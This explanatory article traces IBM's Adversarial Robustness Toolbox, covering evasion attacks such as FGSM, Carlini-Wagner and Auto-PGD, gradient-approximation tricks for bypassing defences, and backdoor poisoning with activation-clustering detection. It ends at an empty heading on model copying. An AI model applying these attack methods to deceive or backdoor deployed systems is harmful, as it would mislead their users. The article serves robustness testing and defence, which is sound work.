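# IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: its origins in Dublin and its development

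## What is ART, and why did IBM's Dublin laboratory build it?

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library for testing machine-learning models by attacking them, and for defending them against such attacks. IBM's research laboratory in Dublin released it in April 2018. It began as a tool for people who build image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. It now supports many other kinds of model and data. In 2020 IBM gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM built ART because of a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues had demonstrated in 2013. A neural network that labels pictures very accurately can mislabel a picture that looks, to a person, exactly like one it labels correctly.

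### Adversarial examples and the four threats

*The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (Nicolae and Sinn, 2018), the post that launched the library, illustrated the weakness with three images. The first is a photograph of a giant panda, the second is a faint pattern of noise, and the third is the sum of the two. A person still sees the same panda in the third image, but the network labels it "capuchin", a small monkey. An input that someone has deliberately altered in this way is an adversarial example.

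The noise is not random. Anyone who can look inside the network can compute its loss gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error, and then push every pixel a little that way. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, $\varepsilon$, the attacker's perturbation budget. Other attacks use different norms to measure the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels that differ. A claim that a model is robust means very little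 unless it specifies the norm and the budget.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model much less than it might seem, because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another. An attacker can build a substitute network for the same task, attack that, and use the results on the real target. Attackers can also use physical objects instead of altering digital files. Nicolae and Sinn pointed to specially designed glasses that defeat face recognition and to patches on traffic signs that mislead the vision systems of self-driving cars.

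All of these are evasion attacks, which alter a model's input without changing the trained model. The first release of ART dealt only with evasion, but IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page now names three more threats. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to damage or control the resulting model. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An extraction attack copies a model by querying it and learning from its outputs. An inference attack uses a trained model to learn private facts about its training data, such as whether it included a certain person's record.

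A defender has two broad options against evasion. The first is to harden the model by changing its structure, its training data or the way it processes inputs, so that small alterations mislead it less easily. The best-known hardening method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The second is run-time detection, in which a separate check flags suspicious inputs while the system is in use, usually by looking for abnormal activity in the network's inner layers. Unlike hardening alone, detection allows the system to refuse an input, but it sometimes refuses honest users.

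### The paper that came first

The year before the launch, three researchers at the Dublin laboratory, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, had published their own defence in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They argued that adversarial training makes a model robust in only a few directions, usually one per training image, and leaves it easy to fool in all the others. Instead, they proposed two changes that require little computation.

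The first concerns the activation function, the rule by which each unit in a network passes on its signal. The usual rule, ReLU, turns negative signals into zero and passes positive ones on at full strength, however large, so a tiny disturbance at the input can grow from layer to layer. The authors substituted a bounded ReLU, with a ceiling $t$:

$$f_t(x) = \min(\max(x, 0),\, t)$$

Their second change, Gaussian data augmentation, adds copies of each training image (ten in their experiments) with noise drawn from a normal distribution. Although random noise is ineffective as an attack, they argued that it works well as a defence because it covers many directions around each image and makes the network's confidence fall gradually as inputs move away from the training data. Making the copies also takes very little computation because it doesn't require crafting adversarial examples during training.

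They tested both ideas on MNIST and CIFAR10, which are collections of handwritten digits and small colour photographs respectively. The table gives the results of one white-box test with FGSM. "Robustness" is the average size of the smallest change that altered the network's answer, as a fraction of the size of the image. The last column shows which defences IBM then put into ART.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Robustness | In ART? |
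|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.07 | 0.202 | |
| Feature squeezing (fewer colour levels) | 35.61 | 0.143 | From 0.1 |
| Label smoothing (less certain training labels) | 37.06 | 0.152 | From 0.1 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 56.44 | 0.226 | From 0.1 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32 | 0.308 | From 0.1 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 73.96 | 0.440 | From 0.2.0 |
| Gaussian augmentation and bounded ReLU | 69.56 | 0.471 | Augmentation only, from 0.2.0 |

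The first release of ART included two defences that had left the network worse off than no defence in the team's own test, and it omitted the one that had done best. These choices are less odd given that the library was meant to let people compare published methods, good and bad. Feature squeezing also beat every other defence in another of the paper's tests, a black-box attack on MNIST that adds random noise before the FGSM step.

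The evidence for the Dublin defence was also weaker than it looks in the table. On CIFAR10, with adversarial examples transferred from another network, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy under FGSM from 51.55% to 59.96%. Under three of the other four attacks, it beat every competing defence but still did slightly worse than the undefended network (76.80% against 77.76% under the DeepFool attack, for example). The white-box tests used only FGSM and close variants, so they give little evidence of how the defence would perform against stronger attackers.

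The verdict on adversarial training has not held up either. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, revised 2018), Papernot, Faghri and colleagues called it the most successful defence so far. On MNIST, they preferred a version whose training examples come from an attack that takes many small steps from a random starting point, whereas Zantedeschi and colleagues had tested the one-step version. By August 2018, IBM itself was calling adversarial training the state of the art.

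Bounded ReLU is not on the early lists of ART's defences, probably because an activation function is part of the network, and a library that takes in other people's finished models has no easy way to replace it. But ART did adopt the paper's view of measurement. The paper argued that accuracy under attack is not a sufficient score and added three further measures, two of which were in ART from the start.

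### The release of April 2018

IBM released ART on 17 April 2018 and announced it at the RSA Conference, a large computer-security event. In a post the same day, Sridhar Muppidi (2018), then chief technology officer of IBM Security, explained that researchers everywhere were building attacks and defences in a scattered, ad hoc way, and that the Dublin laboratory wanted to fill the gap. Nicolae told him the aim was to have "all methods existing in literature in the same place". At the conference she attacked an image classifier in front of the audience. TechTarget reported in *IBM's new AI toolbox is designed to protect AI systems* that the classifier had recognised a picture as an eagle with 99% accuracy, but after the attack identified it as something else with 71% confidence.

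Nicolae and Sinn intended the library for researchers, who could benchmark new defences against the best existing attacks, and for developers, who could assemble practical defences from ready-made parts. It worked with models from TensorFlow and Keras, two software frameworks for building and training models. It was mainly for image recognition, with support for speech, text and time series to follow. Nicolae and Sinn said it would help users measure how robust a model is, harden it, and detect attacks at run time.

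The code matched the first two. IBM's notes for version 0.1, which a release-tracking site preserves as NewReleases' *ART 0.1.0*, list seven attacks, a handful of hardening methods and three measures of robustness:

- Empirical robustness is the measure in the table above, the average relative size of the smallest change that fools the model under a given attack.
- Loss sensitivity is the average size of the model's gradient over a set of inputs. It estimates how sharply the output can swing when the input barely moves, and it needs no attack at all.
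- The CLEVER score estimates, for a single input, a distance within which no change of any kind should alter the answer.

The first two come from the 2017 paper. Having all three guards against the common mistake of overestimating a model's robustness. Empirical robustness depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes any model look strong.

Run-time detection, however, was one of the three advertised aims and had not been implemented at launch. NewReleases' *ART 0.2.0*, the notes for the next version, lists a basic interface for detectors with "no concrete method implemented for now". IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* presented the detection module as a new feature in August 2018.

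ART was simple enough to use that the magazine Computer Vision News could print and explain a complete example in May 2018. The short script loads CIFAR10, trains a network, attacks it with DeepFool, measures the effect and retrains the network with the attacked images included. The network was one of a few standard designs that came with ART.

The project's white paper, a technical description of every method in the library, is the easiest place to find out who was behind it. Nicolae and Sinn mentioned at launch that it was in preparation. IBM revised it as the software grew and put the version number in the title. The v0.3.0 edition, as IBM Research cited it that August, has eleven authors. Maria-Irina Nicolae, Mathieu Sinn, Minh Ngoc Tran, Ambrish Rawat and Martin Wistuba worked in Dublin, where Valentina Zantedeschi had been an intern. Nathalie Baracaldo, Bryant Chen, Heiko Ludwig, Ian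 Molloy and Ben Edwards came from IBM's American laboratories at Almaden in California and Yorktown Heights in New York. Baracaldo, Chen and Ludwig had already published on poisoning in 2017, and a defence against poisoning was the main new feature of v0.3.0. Beat Buesser first appears as an author in a later edition, by v1.0.0 at the latest, so he does not seem to have been one of the founders.

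### Was ART different from CleverHans and Foolbox?

Two well-known libraries already did part of this work. CleverHans came from a group centred on Google Brain and Pennsylvania State University, and Foolbox came from the University of Tübingen. Both grew out of a problem with comparing results. If a paper reports that a model keeps 95% accuracy under attack, the model may be robust, or the author may have programmed the attack badly. Papernot and colleagues wanted standard versions of each attack so that readers could rule out the second explanation. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) went further and recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds, because any one attack can fail for its own reasons. That only works if somebody has collected the attacks in one place, so Nicolae's aim was not new.

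Nicolae and Sinn instead said that ART differed in its "focus on defence methods, and on the composability of practical defence systems". Muppidi wrote more bluntly that most earlier libraries offered only collections of attacks. This is how the three libraries compared in the first half of 2018.

| | ART 0.1 | CleverHans 2.1.0 | Foolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 7 | 11 | More than 15 |
| Defences | Feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, label smoothing, adversarial training (ordinary and virtual) | Adversarial training | None |
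| Frameworks | TensorFlow, Keras | Built in TensorFlow; also accepts models from Keras and similar tools | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, Theano, Lasagne, MXNet |

IBM was right about the number of defences. An independent paper, *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), also gives the lack of defensive strategies as the limitation of both older libraries. This is a little unfair to CleverHans, whose one defence was adversarial training in its standard form. Its training function accepts adversarial examples and averages the loss on them with the loss on clean inputs.

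The benefit of composability is harder to establish. The defences that transform data before it reaches the model share one interface in ART, so a developer can easily apply one after another. But neither launch post includes a measurement of whether a stack of defences protects a model better than its best single member. The 2017 paper does include one, with mixed results. Adding bounded ReLU to Gaussian augmentation raised robustness from 0.440 to 0.471 but lowered accuracy from 73.96% to 69.56%. IBM Research also conceded in August 2018 that adversaries who know about a defence can efficiently bypass it, and named such adaptive attackers as a key next step for the project.

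ART's first release had a weaker collection of attacks than CleverHans or Foolbox. It included two that neither of them listed: NewtonFool, which gradually lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, and the universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that fools a model on many different images. But ART lacked projected gradient descent until v0.3.0. CleverHans already offered this attack, which takes many steps from random starting points. ART's first release also had no attacks built for a black-box attacker, whereas Foolbox had the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label, and CleverHans had a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

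Muppidi also claimed that ART, unlike some existing defences, was "platform-agnostic", meaning that it worked with both Keras and TensorFlow. At the time, Foolbox worked with six frameworks. IBM's developers seem to have seen the gap themselves. Version 0.2.0 added PyTorch and removed the built-in network designs, and they wrote in its notes that this was the release that "makes ART framework-independent".

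## How can one library attack and defend models built in different frameworks?

Before running an attack in ART, the user puts the model in a wrapper, which was called a classifier in early versions and is now called an estimator. The attack works through this wrapper instead of using the model directly. Every wrapper offers the same few functions, whatever framework the model comes from, so an attack that uses only those functions runs the same way on a PyTorch model as on a Keras one.

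### The wrapper and the attack

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe the design as it stood at the first major release. (Version 1.0 came out in 2019, but the white paper keeps the date of its first edition.) Three functions do most of the work:

- `predict` takes a batch of inputs and returns the model's score for each class.
- `loss_gradient` takes inputs and labels and returns the loss gradient for each input.
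- `class_gradient` returns the gradient of each class's score, for attacks such as DeepFool that compare one class with another.

To evaluate a trained model, the user first wraps it, stating the range of valid input values (0 to 1, say), and calls `predict` on some test images to get the ordinary accuracy. The user then creates an attack object with the wrapped model and calls its `generate` function, which returns altered copies of the images. Calling `predict` on these copies gives the accuracy under attack. All the data is passed as NumPy arrays, Python's common format for tables of numbers, so the attack code doesn't depend on the underlying framework.

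The shared interface also lets other methods use an attack as a component. The universal perturbation method runs any untargeted attack (one that aims to cause any wrong answer) on one image after another and accumulates the results into a single noise pattern. ART's adversarial trainer rotates through a list of attacks and by default replaces half of each training batch with adversarial examples. It can also run the attacks against a different model from the one being trained.

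Black-box attacks need only `predict`, because they only query the model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes a black-box wrapper that requires just a prediction function, the shape of an input and the number of classes. The function could call a remote commercial service. Some black-box attacks, such as HopSkipJump, use only the final label, while others, such as ZOO, need the probabilities. Another wrapper estimates the gradient from repeated predictions so that a white-box attack can run against a black-box model.

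Decision trees need their own interface. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, such as whether income is above 30,000, so its output stays constant until some value crosses a threshold, and then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input. ART's interface for trees has a function, `get_trees`, that returns the trees themselves, so that other code can look for thresholds close to a given input.

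### A worked example

The fast gradient sign method shows what an attack does with these functions. ART's untargeted version adds two details to the basic formula:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, C(x))),\; x_{\min},\; x_{\max}\big)$$

By default, the attack uses the model's prediction, $C(x)$, in place of the correct label. Clipping moves any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying true labels because of "label leaking", in which a one-step attack leaves traces of the correct label in the altered image that a model can learn to use.

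Suppose a model with three inputs computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5$ and predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) the score is 0.2, so the model predicts class 1. To increase the loss for class 1, the attack must lower the score, so it reduces the first and third inputs and raises the second. Changing each input by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). All three values are still between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The score is now −0.15, and the prediction changes to class 0.

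Each unit of $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 3.5. An image has thousands of inputs, so this sum can be very large, and a change too small to see can be enough to change the model's prediction.

ART can also search for the smallest perturbation that works by raising $\varepsilon$ one step at a time, up to a limit, until the attack succeeds. With steps of 0.02, the score in the example falls to 0.13, then 0.06, then −0.01, so the search stops at $\varepsilon$ = 0.06. The exact threshold is 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.057, so a coarse step makes the model look slightly more robust than it is.

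A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, so it reverses the sign to reduce the loss for the target class. The white paper includes the minus sign in its formula for the $L_\infty$ norm but seems to omit it by mistake from the formula for the 1- and 2-norms. In the example, using the printed 2-norm formula to target class 0 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would raise the score from 0.2 to about 0.43, away from the target.

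### Where ART's versions differ from the originals

ART's developers rewrote published attacks to fit the common interface and sometimes changed them in the process. Their change to the Jacobian saliency map attack, which fools a model by altering only a few pixels, is a clear improvement. At each step, the original method computes two quantities for every pair of pixels. The first, $\alpha$, is the effect of raising both pixels on the probability of the target class, and the second, $\beta$, is the combined effect on the probabilities of all other classes. Among the pairs with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$, the method then picks the one with the largest product $|\alpha\beta|$.

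But the probabilities always sum to one, so whatever the target class gains, the others lose, and $\beta = -\alpha$. The product is therefore $\alpha^2$, and the best pair consists of the two pixels with the largest gradients for the target class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values and more than 11 billion pairs, but ART needs only one pass through the values and no longer computes gradients for the other classes. IBM Research reported that this made the attack practical on high-resolution images for the first time. The shortcut is exact only for probabilities. Some other implementations use logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Logits do not sum to a constant, so the two variants can choose different pixels.

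The Carlini-Wagner attack is a less happy case. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

where $\ell(x')$ is zero once the attack has succeeded by a chosen margin and positive until then. A large $c$ favours success and a small $c$ favours a small change, so the attack tries a series of values to find the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. For the minimisation itself, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes as it goes. ART v1.0 used plain gradient descent with a line search, which halves or doubles the step until it finds a good length. ART's $L_\infty$ version departs further. It looks for any adversarial example within a budget that the user sets, whereas the original tries to make the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.

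### Independent tests of ART's attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attack's code matters by comparing 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from ART, five other libraries and the inventors' own code. It mostly used each library's default settings and allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward (prediction) and backward (gradient) passes.

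Their score compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. They plot the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area under the curve, which is small for a strong attack. The score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, $A$ is the area for the attack under test, $A^*$ is the area for the best combined result, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which that combined result brings accuracy to zero. An attack that always matches the best combined result scores 100%.

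ART's worst known result concerns Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the 1-norm, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of restarting the attack from five random points, where the original uses one. The extra restarts use up the permitted number of passes before the search reaches smaller perturbation budgets. The gap therefore comes partly from the cap on passes, and a user with time to run more could narrow it.

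The table shows the 2-norm results as scores (%) against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and against one hardened by adversarial training.

| Attack | ART, undefended | Comparison, undefended | ART, hardened | Comparison, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 96.1 | 93.6 (Foolbox) | 93.3 | 86.4 (Foolbox) |
| Auto-PGD | 95.8 | 97.9 (original) | 54.3 | 96.0 (original) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 84.8 | 95.8 (Foolbox) | 68.8 | 94.4 (Foolbox) |
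| DeepFool | 47.9 | 67.2 (Foolbox) | 48.1 | 50.0 (Foolbox) |

ART's ordinary projected gradient descent beat Foolbox's on both networks. Its Auto-PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks fell furthest behind on the hardened network, where users most need a strong attack. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack fooled that network on only 61% of images, even with no limit on how much it could change them, while Foolbox's fooled it on all of them. This may be partly because ART's version wasted computation, making about three backward passes for every forward pass, while Foolbox's made one. It is unclear whether the line search also contributed.

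ART's basic iterative method came last among the 2-norm attacks at 22.6%, one of the library's lowest scores. That score may be unfair because, according to the white paper, the attack controls the $L_\infty$ norm, so the test may have used a measure that the attack does not aim to minimise.

Cinà and colleagues also found problems outside ART, including code that crashed in Foolbox, in TorchAttacks and in one attack's original release. Even the inventors' own version of Auto-PGD scored only 36.2% in the 2-norm on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against 95.9% for another library's version with a different loss function. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeated the finding about ART's Auto-PGD in a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, and advised practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. For an ART user, the easiest precaution is to run several attacks,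 as Foolbox's developers recommended, and plain projected gradient descent should be among them.

### Defences inside the wrapper

Most of ART's defences against evasion are preprocessors, which transform an input before it reaches the model. The user passes them to the wrapper as a list, and the wrapper applies them in order. Label smoothing changes the labels during training, spatial smoothing blurs images at prediction, and feature squeezing acts at both stages. An attack then works on the model and its defences as a single object.

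If $g$ is the preprocessor and $f$ the model, an attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$, but many preprocessors have no useful gradient. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds each value down to one of a few levels. In the worked example, rounding down to multiples of 1/7 turns (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) into (3/7, 2/7, 1/7), and the score becomes 0.14, still class 1. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded values, so the true gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged, which makes the model look perfectly robust.

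An attacker can get round this by applying the preprocessor as usual when computing the answer but pretending, when computing the gradient, that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

The approximation works because a preprocessor has to leave an image roughly unchanged. In the example, the approximation gives the same direction as before, and the altered input (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) rounds down to (2/7, 3/7, 0). The score is −0.36, so the attack succeeds by a wider margin than without the defence.

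*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In ART, each preprocessor has an `estimate_gradient` function that supplies either the true gradient or an approximation, and `loss_gradient` uses it automatically. The rival library advertorch, which works only with PyTorch, has a separate wrapper in which the user chooses the function that replaces the defence in the gradient calculation (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019, *advertorch v0.1*). The wrapper takes more effort to use than ART's automatic method, but it makes the approximation visible.

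### The objection that the defences do not work

Athalye and colleagues used such methods to test nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

Several of these defences are in ART. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' own attack but 0% under the new one. When it was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up the image, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. JPEG compression, total variance minimisation (which rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels) and the reduction of colour levels came from a single paper, and the strongest defence in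 that paper fell to 0% on ImageNet. Only the two defences based on adversarial training were as robust as claimed.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reports a similar result from a later test, in which JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and colour reduction all left accuracy below 5% after 50 rounds of attack. Athalye and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner reported that the Dublin laboratory's own defence from that year was not robust either.

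This is harder to excuse because Athalye and colleagues released their results in February 2018, two months before the first version of ART. That version did not include thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, JPEG compression or total variance minimisation. IBM added all four later, and the v1.0 white paper still describes JPEG compression as able to "dramatically reduce" the effect of attacks.

IBM Research responded by aiming to make ART a place for studying adaptive attackers, because until then people had shown how to bypass defences mostly in an ad hoc way. ART v1.0 went some way towards this by including two of the three techniques that Athalye and colleagues used. One was approximate gradients. The other was Expectation over Transformation, which defeats defences that depend on randomness by averaging the gradient over many random changes to the input.

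If a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one, the defence is probably hiding the model's gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a model defended by thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the inventors' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples copied from another model. ART includes both white-box and black-box attacks, so a user can run this comparison in a few lines of code.

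Still, an automatic approximation falls short of a full adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues designed a smooth substitute specifically for thermometer encoding, and they found that even the right kind of approximation often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. ART also cannot account for a defence that the user applies outside the wrapper. ART's attacks can therefore provide good evidence that a defence fails, but only much weaker evidence that it works.

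### From two frameworks to ten, and back

After TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, IBM added support for MXNet, another neural network framework, in August 2018. Version 1.0 added support for models other than neural networks, from scikit-learn, a general library of classical methods; XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build large collections of decision trees; and GPy, a library for Gaussian processes, which give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. IBM Research explained that businesses often keep their data in tables, where these methods are common. Version 1.0 also supported TensorFlow 2 alongside TensorFlow 1.

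The wrapper made this expansion possible without rewriting every attack. The notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, one of the ART examples on nbviewer, imports projected gradient descent, an attack best known from neural networks, to use on a Gaussian process. The attack needs a loss gradient, which the GPy wrapper can supply. Not every combination works, because each attack specifies the kind of wrapper it requires. According to the changelog on PyUp, version 1.0.1 improved the error messages for invalid pairings after feedback from the first users.

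The change from classifiers to estimators came later, between versions 1.2.0 and 1.7.0, probably in 2020. NewReleases' *ART 1.2.0* still refers to classifiers throughout, while a later changelog on Safety CLI refers to estimators, including one for object detection (locating things in a picture). The new name fits a library that no longer dealt only with classification. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.7.0*, users could by then give the black-box Square Attack their own loss and definition of success, and so apply it to other image tasks.

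Many networks behave differently in training, when they may switch off units at random. Users previously had to switch them in and out of training mode themselves, but according to the Safety CLI changelog, ART now sets the correct mode for each operation. This removes one way of getting a misleading gradient.

In 2023 IBM added support for models from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Nathalie Baracaldo told VentureBeat that this would let people use ART's attacks and defences on the site's many current models.

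Version 1.20.0 also dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks and tools written only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Dropping a framework can remove attacks because ART is less independent of frameworks than its basic design suggests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists separate NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions of projected gradient descent, and several attacks that exist for only one framework. Recent additions favour PyTorch. Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the project's release notes, lists a composite attack and a new form of adversarial training added in version 1.17.0, both for PyTorch only.

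## How did ART grow from evasion to poisoning, extraction and inference?

ART dealt only with evasion until August 2018, when IBM announced a way to detect poisoned training data. Version 1.1.0 added attacks that copy a model, and version 1.3.0 added attacks that expose private training data. The table shows the main steps, and its exact dates for 2018 and 2019 come from *Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolbox (ART) v1.0*, an upload record on PyPI, the main site for Python packages.

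| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | 19 September 2018 (announced in August) | Detection of backdoors in training data |
| 1.0.0 | 12 September 2019 | Tabular data and tree models |
| 1.1.0 | Late 2019 or 2020 | Extraction attacks and defences |
| 1.2.0 | 2020 | Backdoor poisoning attack |
| 1.3.0 | 2020 | Attribute inference, model inversion, object detection |
| 1.4.0 | About September 2020 | Membership inference, speech recognition |
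| 1.7.0 | 15 June 2021 | Attacks on malware detectors and on tabular data |
| 1.9.0 | 18 December 2021 | Object tracking, shadow models |
| 1.10.0 | 16 March 2022 | Further poisoning attacks |
| 1.13.0 and 1.14.0 | 2022–2023 | Certified training, poisoning of object detectors |
| 1.20.0 | 2025 | Newer YOLO object detectors, GREAT Score |

### How activation clustering finds a backdoor

IBM announced version 0.3.0 at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Its new defence against poisoning was activation clustering, which *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) later described in full. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker supplies part of the training data for a network that classifies traffic signs. The attacker adds a sticky note to some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained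 network classifies ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests, but it classifies any stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit.

The network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same answer for different reasons. In the real sign it recognises the features of a speed limit, while in the poisoned one it recognises a stop sign plus a note. This difference shows up in the activations, the strengths of the signals inside the network. The method looks for it in five steps:

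1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and group them by the class that the network predicts.
3. Compress each set of activations to about ten numbers, using independent component analysis. Distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
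4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearer of two centres and then moves the centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is the hard one, because k-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a cluster is poisoned. The most thorough, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If $l$ examples receive their given label and $p$ receive the most common other label, the score is $l/p$, and a score below 1 suggests poison. The new model was not trained on the false labels, so it usually classifies the poisoned stop signs as stop signs, which also reveals the class the poison came from.

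The other two ways don't require retraining. One compares the clusters' sizes, since poisoned data is usually a minority. The other computes a silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review. Its accuracy was also at least 99.9% when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which might have led k-means to separate the digits instead of the poisoned examples.

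Those figures show how well the clusters match the poison, but a user must still work out which clusters are suspicious. The next table gives the range of each measure over ten classes, each tested with and without poison.

| Measure | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
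| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only reclassification leaves a wide gap. The 29% came from a class of warning signs in which 30% of the examples were poison, so cluster size is a safe guide only if the user knows that the poison is a small minority. The same class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. In the v1.0 white paper, Nicolae and colleagues list cluster size, the distance between clusters and their cohesiveness as ART's ways of deciding which clusters are poisoned, but they do not mention reclassification, which outperformed cluster size and silhouette score in IBM's own test. ART also displays the images in each cluster, so a person can spot, for example, a group of fours with a small dot among the fives.

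Once a user has found the poisoned examples, the quickest repair is to correct their labels and continue training. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through all the data when training from scratch. The repair cut the error rate from more than 30% in every class to at most 1.6%.

### When activation clustering fails

The method needs the training data, so it cannot be used by someone who has only a downloaded model. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.4.0* lists Neural Cleanse, a defence for that case, which takes a suspect model and returns a repaired one. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker controls some of the data but not the training process and, for their silhouette test, that poison makes up less than half of a class. They saw no obvious way for such an attacker to evade the method, but left the question for future work.

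Subtle triggers are also a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR10 images.

A model can also have a backdoor that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that work as triggers in models trained on clean data. When the researchers applied activation clustering to images with and without these triggers, the silhouette scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers. IBM did not design the method for this case, but a clean result from it still doesn't prove that a model has no trigger.

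### Tables and decision trees

Version 1.0 supported the models that businesses use on tabular data, but methods designed for pictures don't always make sense for tables. People can't see a 1% change to every pixel, but a table may mix ages, incomes and yes-or-no answers, and a bank clerk might notice an odd value in any of them. Trusted-AI did not add LowProFool, an attack designed to make inconspicuous changes to tabular data, until version 1.7.0.

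Version 1.0 included a way to verify the robustness of models made of many decision trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of possible inputs, such as people aged 30 to 40 with incomes above 30,000. The model's answer depends on one leaf from each tree, so the verifier looks for combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap near the original input. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, they all share a common region, so the search becomes the standard graph problem of finding cliques, which are groups of points that all connect to one another. The verifier then gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer, which testing with attacks cannot guarantee.

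By October 2019 ART also included its first poisoning attack, which targeted support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier. The library had already offered a defence against poisoning for more than a year. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.2.0* lists a general backdoor attack, which let users plant triggers like those that activation clustering is meant to detect.

### Copying a model

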